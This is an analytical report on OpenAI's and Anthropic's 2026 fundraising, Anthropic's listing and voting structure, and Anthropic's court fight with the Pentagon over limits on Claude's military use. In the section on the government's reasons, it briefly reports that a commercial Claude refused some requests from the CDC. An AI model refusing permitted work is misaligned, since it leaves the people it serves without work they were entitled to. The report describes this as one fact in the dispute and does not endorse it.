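OpenAI and Anthropic both sought money from investors in autumn 2026 and got very different terms. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November and raised about $105 billion by selling roughly 7% of the company. OpenAI had removed the profit caps that used to deter investors, but in early December it was still trying to finish raising $20 billion.

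### Valuations since 2025

| Date | Lab | Money raised, $ billion | Valuation, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anthropic | 3.5 | 61.5 |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | 40 | 300 |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | 13 | 183 |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | 0 (staff sold 6.6 of their own shares) | 500 |
| November 2025 | Anthropic | Deals with Nvidia and Microsoft | 350 |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | 122 | 852 |
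| May 2026 | Anthropic | 65 | 965 |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | 11 of up to 20 | 1,250 |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | 105 | 1,500 |

Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) gives Anthropic's 2025 valuations. The May 2026 round valued Anthropic above OpenAI for the first time, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). The October 2025 share sale, described in Mediafax's *OpenAI vinde acțiuni de 6,6 miliarde de dolari pentru a-și motiva angajații*, gave OpenAI a new valuation but no cash.

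Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank promised most of OpenAI's March funding. Amazon committed $50 billion and the other two $30 billion each, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Amazon and Nvidia could accept a high share price because they also expected to sell computing and chips to OpenAI. The firms OpenAI approached in the autumn were mostly financial investors, which profit only if the shares gain value.

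### OpenAI's smaller round

OpenAI set out to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and cut both figures as AI shares fell. By 6 November it had received about $11 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*, a Bloomberg story. The asset managers Coatue and T. Rowe Price were among the investors. Two investors told Reuters that OpenAI had first wanted a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*.

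Journal du Net's *OpenAI lève 11 milliards de dollars* (2026) treats the $1.25 trillion as a pre-money valuation and reports that Friar confirmed the figure on television. The Rio Times' *OpenAI Reportedly Raises US$11 Billion* (2026) says nobody has confirmed whether it is measured on the same post-money basis as March's $852 billion. The difference is small here, since OpenAI's shares gained about 47% after March if the $1.25 trillion is pre-money and about 44% if it includes $20 billion of new money.

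The lower price cost OpenAI's existing shareholders very little. Raising $20 billion at a pre-money valuation of $1.25 trillion gives new investors 1.57% of the company, compared with 1.41% at $1.4 trillion, a difference worth about $2 billion. The $10 billion cut in the size of the round matters more, but it equals only about two months of OpenAI's cash burn.

OpenAI could therefore afford to wait. It had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September, and it gave investors more time instead of cutting the price again (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects to burn $45bn in cash this year, The Information reports*). In Nash's terms, its outside option was still good. But each month of waiting used up several billion dollars, and OpenAI had a reason to settle on a price before listing, which it hoped to do in the first half of 2027.

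### What investors objected to

The fullest account of investors' objections is a Financial Times story that relied on six people familiar with the round, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026). The main objection was to OpenAI's losses compared with Anthropic's. "They do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another," an investor in both companies said. At $1.25 trillion, OpenAI's valuation was 17% below Anthropic's at listing.

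| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation, $ billion | 1,250 | 1,500 |
| Third-quarter revenue × 4, $ billion | 40 | 68 |
| Valuation divided by that revenue | 31 | 22 |
| Third-quarter operating loss, $ billion | 13.5 | 0.6 |

These figures support the investor. At Anthropic's ratio, OpenAI would be worth about $880 billion, 41% less than Anthropic. But Anthropic counts partner sales gross. Deducting the fees it pays partners would raise its ratio to about 26 and OpenAI's comparable value to about $1.06 trillion, still 29% below Anthropic's. OpenAI does better if investors use its $50 billion run rate, which gives a ratio of 25, but neither method accounts for OpenAI's much larger losses.

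TechCentral.ie lists other complaints from the same story. Some backers disliked how OpenAI presented the lower valuation as a benefit to them. Critics doubted non-binding spending commitments and found OpenAI's annualized figures ambiguous, which was reasonable after the confusion over $70 billion. Some advisers reported an unprecedented lack of interest among wealthy private clients, although individuals had put about $3 billion into the March round through banks.

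OpenAI answered that its annualized revenue had grown more than 70% in the third quarter and that its business run rate had doubled. It also cited its 1.2 billion weekly users and its forecast of $105 billion in revenue for 2027. The growth figures were accurate but out of date, because sales had since stalled.

### Borrowing instead of selling shares

A lab that can borrow cheaply does not have to accept what share buyers offer. OpenAI wants to borrow, but it has no credit rating from Moody's, S&P or Fitch, so lenders charge it more.

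Anthropic is only somewhat better placed. Its BB+ grade comes from a smaller agency, Kroll, and bond-fund managers expect the big three agencies to put it in the same range, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s $900 billion AI spending plan raises junk bond fears*. Many pension funds and insurers are not allowed to buy bonds below investment grade. The market for investment-grade company bonds is $8.6 trillion, compared with $1.7 trillion for riskier ones, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Potential Bond Issues May Be Rated Junk Despite $1.1 Trillion Valuation*. Amodei has said he hopes for an investment-grade rating.

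Lenders' doubts concern Anthropic's compute contracts more than its present finances. A portfolio manager quoted in The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026) described "very strong liquidity and extraordinary future obligations". In September, banks led by Morgan Stanley agreed to lend Anthropic up to $15 billion on request, five times the earlier limit. The interest rate depends on Anthropic's credit rating and is half a percentage point higher at BBB-, the lowest investment grade, than at A. That difference would be $75 million a year if Anthropic borrowed the full amount, which is trivial for the company. It would benefit much more from the access to large lenders that a better rating gives.

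### Money from the Gulf

Funds from the United Arab Emirates, including Abu Dhabi's technology investor MGX, discussed putting up to $10 billion into OpenAI's round when its target was still $30 billion, according to Asianet Newsable. The same offer would be up to half of the round, rather than a third, after the target fell to $20 billion. Keeping that offer while other investors withdrew would make the funds harder for OpenAI to refuse.

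MGX took part in the November payment, though Reuters did not report how much it put in. The week before, OpenAI signed a multi-year agreement with Abu Dhabi's state oil company, ADNOC, and the Emirati AI company G42, according to Habertürk's *OpenAI'ın değeri 1,25 trilyon dolar oldu* (2026). ADNOC will use OpenAI's models for production, refining and trading, with computing based in the UAE. There is no evidence that either deal was a condition of the other, and ADNOC also had ordinary business reasons to buy AI, but the timing suggests the two deals may have been connected.

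Anthropic had faced the same choice a year earlier. In July 2025 WIRED published a memo in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He accepted that this would probably enrich dictators and said he was not happy about it, but he thought staying at the frontier would be much harder without Gulf capital.

Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's funding round in September 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation* (2025). Anthropic had originally wanted $5 billion and raised $13 billion, so it could have met that target without Qatar unless Qatar put in more than $8 billion. Amodei's argument was about the far larger sums that later models would need. MGX has also invested in Anthropic.

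The memo puts financial need ahead of a political objection, as resource dependence theory would predict. It does not show that Gulf investors gained any say over Anthropic, whose voting rules give outside investors little formal power.

### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic announced on 1 June 2026 that it had filed a confidential draft of its prospectus. OpenAI filed its own draft the same month, but only Anthropic went ahead with a listing that year.

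Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 range it had offered, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The public offering raised a record $81.3 billion. About $79.4 billion of that went to Anthropic, Hindustan Times reports, and the rest went to its founders, who each sold about $280 million of shares. Anthropic also planned to sell another $26 billion of shares privately to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

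Reported valuations of Anthropic differ by hundreds of billions of dollars because they include different shares. The $1.5 trillion valuation is based on about 18 billion shares, including staff options and other shares that Anthropic has promised but not issued. The $1.18 trillion that some outlets reported after the second day of trading covers only the roughly 13 billion shares already issued. Valuations in private funding rounds usually include promised shares, so the larger figure is the better comparison with OpenAI's $1.25 trillion.

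At the $2 trillion valuation that some investors had expected, Anthropic could have raised the same $105 billion by selling about 5.3% of the company instead of 7%. The extra shares were worth about $26 billion at the offer price. OpenAI's shareholders lost only $2 billion through its price cut, because OpenAI sold much less stock.

### How a public price affected OpenAI's negotiation

Before 19 November, an investor who preferred Anthropic had to wait for an allocation in a private round or buy from an existing shareholder. After that, anyone could buy its shares and sell them the next day. This improved the outside option of everyone negotiating with OpenAI, whose shares are much harder to sell before it lists.

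An investor who expects OpenAI to list at $1.25 trillion in six months, and wants a 10% return for holding shares that are hard to sell until then, would invest at a valuation of no more than about $1.14 trillion. Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to list below $1.25 trillion unless sentiment improved quickly. Anyone who agreed with them would have expected to lose money on the round.

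Anthropic's listing cannot explain OpenAI's first valuation cut, because OpenAI had already taken $11 billion at the lower valuation almost two weeks before the listing. By then, AI shares had been falling since early October, and Anthropic had published its accounts, which let investors compare the two companies' losses line by line.

A weak market does not explain all of OpenAI's difficulty either. On 6 November, possible buyers of Anthropic's shares were discussing a valuation of $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion, and less than two weeks later they bought at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The main US share indexes fell to seven-month lows on the day Anthropic's shares began trading (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). OpenAI was raising money in the same market and could not fill a round a fifth the size of Anthropic's offering.

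The two labs were partly competing for the same money. The investment firm Altimeter asked for $5 billion of Anthropic's shares, its largest request ever and more than half of the $9 billion OpenAI still needed. In the same week, Altman said that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply. Anthropic's sale supports this, but OpenAI's round suggests that demand depended heavily on the company and the price.

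Anthropic's share price was an unsteady guide to OpenAI's value. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day, fell to $81.90 the following Tuesday and reached $126 on 4 December. Counting promised shares, Anthropic's value ranged from about $1.5 trillion to $2.3 trillion in just over two weeks. The fall in late November gave OpenAI's investors a reason to ask for a lower price. The recovery in December helped OpenAI's case, but the report that OpenAI's sales had stalled came out at about the same time.

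### Seven founders and a trust

Anthropic gave its new investors very little control. It has five classes of shares, which Financial Express describes:

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and staff | One per share on general matters | Yes |
| F (a single share) | Founder LLC, a company made up of the seven founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
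| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| N | Mainly strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| E | Staff other than the founders | A few special matters | No |

The Class F share always carries 50.1% of the vote, however many shares Anthropic issues, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. If the Class A shares carry 7.5 billion votes, the Class F share carries about 7.53 billion. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use it, so any four can decide, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. If they cannot reach a majority, the share's votes generally follow those of the Class A holders.

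The founders also own Class A shares, which bring their combined voting power to about 61%. Their right to profits is much smaller, because they own about 9% of all shares, including promised ones, as calculated from the holdings in Financial Express. They have pledged to give 80% of their stakes to charity.

The trust chooses four of the seven directors, and the founders can decide who is elected to the other three seats. The trustees, who include former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, have no financial interest in Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. They cannot dismiss Amodei themselves, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, but they can elect directors who would.

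Thezvi reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if employees support them, and calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If so, the people the trust is meant to check could defeat it by acting together. OpenAI's nonprofit board had a similar weakness in 2023, when staff support brought Altman back after the board removed him.

The founders' special vote ends if fewer than three of them remain in Founder LLC for 90 days in a row, followed by a 450-day transition, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Public shareholders would then elect the directors the trust does not choose. Replacing those directors would still take several years because the board would switch to staggered three-year terms, KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports.

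Large investors object to such arrangements in principle. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII), whose members include big pension funds, holds that every common share should have one vote, and in 2025 it extended its policy to other devices that have the same effect as unequal voting rights (CII's *Responding to Stealth Dual-Class Stock*). The policy is not binding, and investors still paid a price above Anthropic's original range. Anthropic had to compromise on its valuation but gave up almost no control.

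### What shareholders can still do

Anthropic's shareholders can sell, sue or refuse to provide more money. Selling lowers the share price, though it does not remove a director. A lower price makes it more expensive to pay staff in shares and gives researchers who own shares a reason to look for other jobs.

Shareholders could sue over Anthropic putting safety before profit, but winning would be difficult. Anthropic, like OpenAI, is a public benefit corporation. Under Delaware law, shareholders who together own $2 million of such a company's listed shares (about 24,000 shares at Anthropic's offer price) can sue over how its directors balance profit against the public benefit. But the law protects a decision if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest and acted within the bounds of sound judgement. Anthropic has also warned investors that it might delay or abandon opportunities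 for the sake of its mission, so they can hardly claim that it misled them about this.

Investors can influence a company by refusing to invest again only if it needs the money. Anthropic has about $237 billion of cash and short-term investments, including proceeds from the listing and the private placement. On the same assumptions as before, with revenue at the third-quarter pace and no new contracts, that would last almost to the end of 2030. OpenAI needs to raise money again sooner, so its shareholders have much more of this influence.

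### Does capital let a lab slow down?

At the ceremony that opened trading, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its AI systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said. He argued that the listing strengthened the company's finances and therefore its resolve.

The arithmetic supports his view on whether Anthropic could pay for a pause. If it stopped training new models for a year and lost half its customers, it would have about $15 billion to put towards roughly $70 billion of fixed payments due in the year to September 2027, and would need to take about $55 billion from its savings. At the end of 2025 it held only $20.3 billion, so a bill like that would have forced it to ask investors for money in the middle of the pause.

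A short pause in training might even increase Anthropic's income. In the first half of 2026, the compute that served customers cost less than $3 billion and brought in $16.3 billion. If customers wanted more compute than Anthropic had, it could sell them some of the capacity it stopped using for training. The fixed payments are therefore a smaller obstacle to a pause than they look, at least until customers start to leave.

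Shareholders would lose more than the company would. If investors expect a return of 15% a year and a pause delayed all of Anthropic's future profits by a year, its value would fall by 13%, or about $195 billion at the listing valuation. This assumes that rivals pause too. If they didn't, customers could move to better models, and Anthropic might never regain much of the lost growth.

The founders' voting control means that shareholders could not stop a pause, but it does not keep competitors from continuing. This may be why Anthropic's prospectus is more cautious than Amodei's speech. According to thezvi, the company says in the prospectus that it would accept outside evaluators unilaterally, but that other measures for pacing development have to apply to the whole industry. It also describes using AI to build better AI as central to its business, and expects to lose to rivals if it fails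 at this. A promise to slow down only if others do is easier to keep than an unconditional one, and more money does little to make Anthropic promise to slow down regardless of its rivals.

Anthropic has held back products before, but that record is not conclusive. In April 2026 it limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. It has also chosen not to make image and video generators, so that it could use the compute for research and safety. Neither choice seems to have cost it much. Its revenue grew 144% in the quarter when it restricted Mythos Preview, and because it was short of compute, it had commercial reasons to avoid products that use a lot of it.

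OpenAI's delayed listing is harder to interpret. An NPR report carried by WGCU says Altman postponed it after the Hugging Face incident, which suggests a safety reason. TechCentral.ie attributes the delay to Anthropic's listing, but the delay came first, since Bloomberg was already describing it in early November. The fall in AI shares does not explain the delay either, because it began in early October, after OpenAI had put off the listing and started its private round. Legal reasons may have contributed, since a company under state investigation has to explain the investigation in its prospectus.

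The delay made OpenAI rely on private investors just as they became harder to persuade. A pause in training would be riskier for OpenAI than for Anthropic, because OpenAI burns about $14 billion a quarter and its valuation depends on a forecast that revenue will triple in 2027.

Anthropic has the longest record of how money affects such promises. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, by itbb, reports that Anthropic's first safety policy, in September 2023, stated that its rules "implicitly" required it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. The company was then worth about $4 billion. Anthropic dropped the binding promise before the listing, according to *The Filing*, a thesythesis.ai blog post that gives a weak explanation for the change. The promise became looser while Anthropic became hundreds of times more valuable and much better able to afford a pause. This is evidence against the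 idea that a lack of money made the promise hard to keep. It does not prove that investors' money weakened the promise, because competition also intensified over those years.

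## Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude without restrictions, which put a defence contract worth up to $200 million at risk. Beyond ending the contract, the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it normally keeps for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, then swore in a court filing that the government's actions could cost the company billions of dollars in revenue that year.

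### Two limits on Claude

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the dispute, and the facts it sets out are mostly undisputed. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, to use the company's AI in more of its work.

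The rules for military use of Claude were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic relied on the contract to enforce these limits, because it could not see how the military used Claude.

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing laws did not anticipate. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

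In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. Exempting Anthropic would have given other suppliers a reason to ask for the same exemption.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, the two sides were mainly arguing about who would decide borderline cases, such as a drone that picks its own targets while a soldier watches and can stop it. Anthropic's terms would let the company object that using such a drone broke the contract, while the Pentagon's terms would leave the law as the only limit on the military.

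### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners. Alternatively, he might obtain Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

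Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred any company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

The formal letter reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had led the talks, had emailed Amodei a new draft contract and written that the two sides were "very close", but they never reached a deal.

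### The government's reasons

Michael had given the official reasons in a four-page memo on 2 March. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, leaving soldiers dependent on a "black box" that a hostile company controlled. He also wrote that Anthropic wanted to approve operational decisions, had used the talks for publicity, and had questioned the use of its technology during active operations.

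The first reason was weak as Michael stated it. Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it, and the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. The government later dropped the argument about secret access and argued instead that Anthropic could secretly train its moral views into a model before the military installed it. This is harder to dismiss, because training does affect what Claude refuses to do and no set of tests covers every situation. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

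However, the same risk exists with any lab's models, and the government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind. In the government's view, Anthropic differed from other labs in that officials no longer trusted it.

The complaint about operational decisions has more substance. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company for permission if it needed an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic presumably meant this as a concession, since the alternative was no exceptions. But a commander could not wait for a company's consent during an attack, so the limits would have restricted the military with or without exceptions.

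The claim that Anthropic had questioned an operation came from one executive's remark to a software supplier. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, defended the government's case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He wrote that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its technology. That is a good argument for buying from another company, but a weaker one for stopping military contractors from using Claude or telling them to end all business with Anthropic.

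Michael gave a broader reason on CNBC in November, saying Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, work that many military suppliers do, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). This doesn't match Lin's account, in which Anthropic had offered to drop every restriction except the two limits.

The same article, citing CNBC, reports that the Pentagon also used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. This shows that officials considered Claude safe enough to use for the time being. They may still have been sincere about the risk, because an army at war cannot replace its software immediately.

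### How the designation reaches other companies

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws. Section 3252 lets the defence secretary keep a supplier out of sensitive national security systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act gives him a similar power but defines risk more broadly. Under the second law, contractors must not use Anthropic's products "as part of the performance" of a Pentagon contract that contains the ban.

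Neither law authorizes Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity. Anthropic told customers in a March statement that even military contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to their Pentagon contracts.

Contractors have reasons to go further than the law requires. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* notes that nobody has settled whether the ban covers an accounting or personnel system that runs on Claude and supports military work indirectly. Contractors across the defence industry have also had to certify that they do not use Anthropic's products, and some may drop Claude altogether to be safe.

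Suppose a company makes $100 million a year in profit from military contracts and saves $1 million a year by using Claude in its accounting department. If it sees a 2% chance of losing those contracts by keeping Claude, the expected loss is $2 million a year, twice the saving. The company will switch to a rival model even though it is 98% sure it is allowed to keep Claude. Anthropic can therefore lose more customers from an unclear ban than from a clear, narrow one.

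Anthropic lost some business unrelated to defence. One of its partners replaced Claude with a rival's model in work for the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines.

Hegseth's ban would have done the most damage if officials had enforced it literally, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft, Anthropic's main cloud suppliers and resellers, all work for the US military. The government spent at most about $100 million a year under its contract with Anthropic, but it was a far more important customer to these three companies than to Anthropic.

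### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because the Supply Chain Security Act sends challenges straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C.

| | San Francisco district court | Washington appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can be a risk | "An adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
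| First ruling | 26 March: blocks the government's actions | 8 April: leaves the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on almost every claim | 25 September: 2–1 for the Pentagon |
| Finding on why the government acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because of the contract dispute |

Lin's March order stopped the government from enforcing Trump's and Hegseth's directives or the Section 3252 designation, but did not require the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic. In August she ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment and had punished Anthropic without first giving it a chance to respond. She relied partly on the timing, since Anthropic had kept the same two limits for two years while officials praised its work, and Hegseth raised the designation only after the dispute became public.

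The appeals court refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the military's need to choose its AI in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. After Lin's August ruling, Michael said Anthropic was still designated a supply-chain risk (the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026)).

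In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic was "manipulating" a product by training restrictions into Claude. The judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but ruled that a supplier's motive does not matter under the law. They also accepted Hegseth's decision to make a clean break instead of reviewing each use of Claude. The ruling does not impose a government-wide ban on Claude.

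Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that because "manipulate" follows words such as "sabotage" in the law, it should also cover only hostile or deceptive acts. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced lawful terms the government disliked. The National Law Review adds that the ruling could apply to ordinary commercial features, such as a software company's ability to cut off a customer who does not pay.

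Under the ruling, officials can also threaten suppliers with designation in future contract talks without having to show that the supplier intends any harm.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could cover every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On 18 November, the government asked the court to refuse, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

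Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the D.C. Circuit to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those cases show that the court is willing to reverse such rulings, but the odds of a rehearing are hard to estimate without knowing how many requests it turned down.

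### What Anthropic said it would lose

Anthropic's executives swore to several estimates in March, which The Standard lists. Annual recurring revenue is the yearly value of continuing contracts.

| Business at risk | Estimated loss | Who made the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Existing and expected Pentagon contracts | More than $150 million of annual recurring revenue | Thiyagu Ramasamy, head of public sector |
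| All work related to the Pentagon | Hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 | Krishna Rao, finance chief |
| All public sector customers | Much or all of more than $500 million of annual recurring revenue | Thiyagu Ramasamy |
| The whole company | Multiple billions of dollars in 2026 | Krishna Rao |

If "multiple billions" means at least $2 billion, the claimed loss for one year was at least 20 times the contract's maximum annual value of $100 million.

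Paul Smith, the company's chief commercial officer, said that talks worth about $180 million with financial institutions had run into trouble, one customer had paused a $15 million contract, and another had cut a $10 million contract to $5 million. Anthropic also lost more than $100 million in expected sales when the partner switched models for its Food and Drug Administration work. More than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. Investors had raised concerns too, and Rao warned that raising money would become more expensive.

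Smith's examples add up to about $300 million, and some of those deals might have gone ahead later. The rest of Rao's figure is a forecast that accounts for how likely each customer was to interpret the ban in the broadest way. For example, if customers who were expected to spend $10 billion had a 30% chance of leaving, such a forecast would show a loss of $3 billion before any had left.

Anthropic was asking for an emergency order, so it also had a reason to make the harm look large. Its lawyer gave Lin a wider range, from hundreds of millions of dollars to billions, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool*.

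### Did the losses happen?

Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $14 billion in February to $47 billion around the end of May, according to Particle News. By the end of September it had booked $33.2 billion of revenue for the year. The dispute did not stop its growth, but Rao could still be right. A loss of $3 billion would be about 9% of the nine-month revenue, and a company that more than doubled its sales in a single quarter could lose that much without a visible dip.

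Rao's forecast also assumed that the government's actions would stand, but Lin blocked most of them after four weeks. According to the National Review opinion piece *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*, the government complied and let employees and contractors keep using Claude.

Anthropic's shortage of computing capacity probably also reduced the damage. If a bank cancelled, Anthropic could sell the same capacity to another customer and lose little revenue.

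The smaller estimates of Anthropic's loss are more credible. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, and by mid-June it said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models, according to Fortune (2026). If Ramasamy's figure of $150 million is right, the loss was about 0.3% of Anthropic's annualized revenue at the end of May.

Anthropic still says its exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, but no court has confirmed that amount. The Washington judges doubted the harm to its reputation and noted that its valuation had passed $900 billion. That is weak evidence against harm, because the valuation might have risen further without the designation.

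The revenue figures stop five days after the September ruling, so they cannot show its effect. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the case ends, and could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

The share price evidence is inconclusive. On the morning of Michael's CNBC interview, the day after Anthropic's stock market debut, its shares were trading about 10% below the previous day's close. But they had already fallen sharply from their opening price before he spoke, and two weeks later they were well above it.

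### Rivals, investors and employees

OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply AI to the Pentagon within hours of the government's break with Anthropic. OpenAI and the Pentagon said they had agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in a memo to staff that leaked to The Information. He also wrote that officials disliked Anthropic for supporting AI regulation and not supporting Trump. Amodei was writing about a competitor that had just taken his customer, so the memo is weak evidence about what OpenAI's agreement allowed.

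The agreement gave the government a better alternative to Anthropic. Hegseth had already told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. But the Pentagon still needed months to replace Claude, and in June it said it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider", which suggests it had relied heavily on Anthropic. Each rival that agreed to supply the military reduced that dependence.

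If every leading lab had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them or do without the best models. Emerson described this as one way for a weaker party to gain power. But each lab could win business by dropping the limits, and competitors who agree on what they will refuse to sell may face antitrust problems.

Employees were more united than their companies. Dozens of researchers from OpenAI and Google told the court that AI could not reliably handle fully autonomous killing and should not be available for mass surveillance of Americans. They signed as individuals, so their employers did not commit to refusing such work. Microsoft filed its own brief supporting Anthropic, focusing on the cost and delay government suppliers would face if they had to remove Claude. Microsoft had a direct interest because it resold Claude and owned shares in Anthropic.

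Google and Amazon, two of Anthropic's biggest investors, were less visible. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) names them as the only public companies that then owned 10% or more of its stock. Neither is on its list of supporters in the Washington case, which includes technology trade associations and smaller investors such as Omidyar Network and the Nathan Cummings Foundation. Amazon and Google sell far more to the government than Anthropic did, so an open fight could have cost them more. They may also have preferred to lobby in private.

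Rao's warning that raising money would become more expensive did not come true. In May, while one designation was still in force, Anthropic raised money at a much higher valuation than before.

Giving in would have harmed Anthropic too. The company told the court that dropping the two limits would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders created it. Researchers who joined for that purpose could leave for other labs, and replacing them might cost more than the contract was worth.

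### What Anthropic could afford to refuse

The contract was worth at most $100 million a year, which was about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2024, 2% in 2025, and less than 1% of its annualized revenue by the time Hegseth gave his ultimatum. Refusing would have hurt Anthropic financially in 2024, but in 2026 the direct loss was less than three days' sales a year.

Anthropic's behaviour fits Pfeffer and Salancik's finding that companies tend to comply with large customers, because the Pentagon had become a small one. Amodei's memo on Gulf money, from the month Anthropic signed the defence contract, shows that the company behaved differently towards investors when it needed more from them.

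By the deadline, Anthropic was risking much more than the contract. But if it had lost $3 billion of its $14 billion in annualized revenue, it would still have been earning at more than twice its 2025 rate. With that revenue and its savings, it could probably have survived, though with much less to spend on new models.

Anthropic could not have survived for long if Amazon, Google and Microsoft had obeyed Hegseth's ban literally, because no amount of revenue would have let it replace their computing power quickly enough. The law and Lin's injunction, not its revenue, protected it from that threat.

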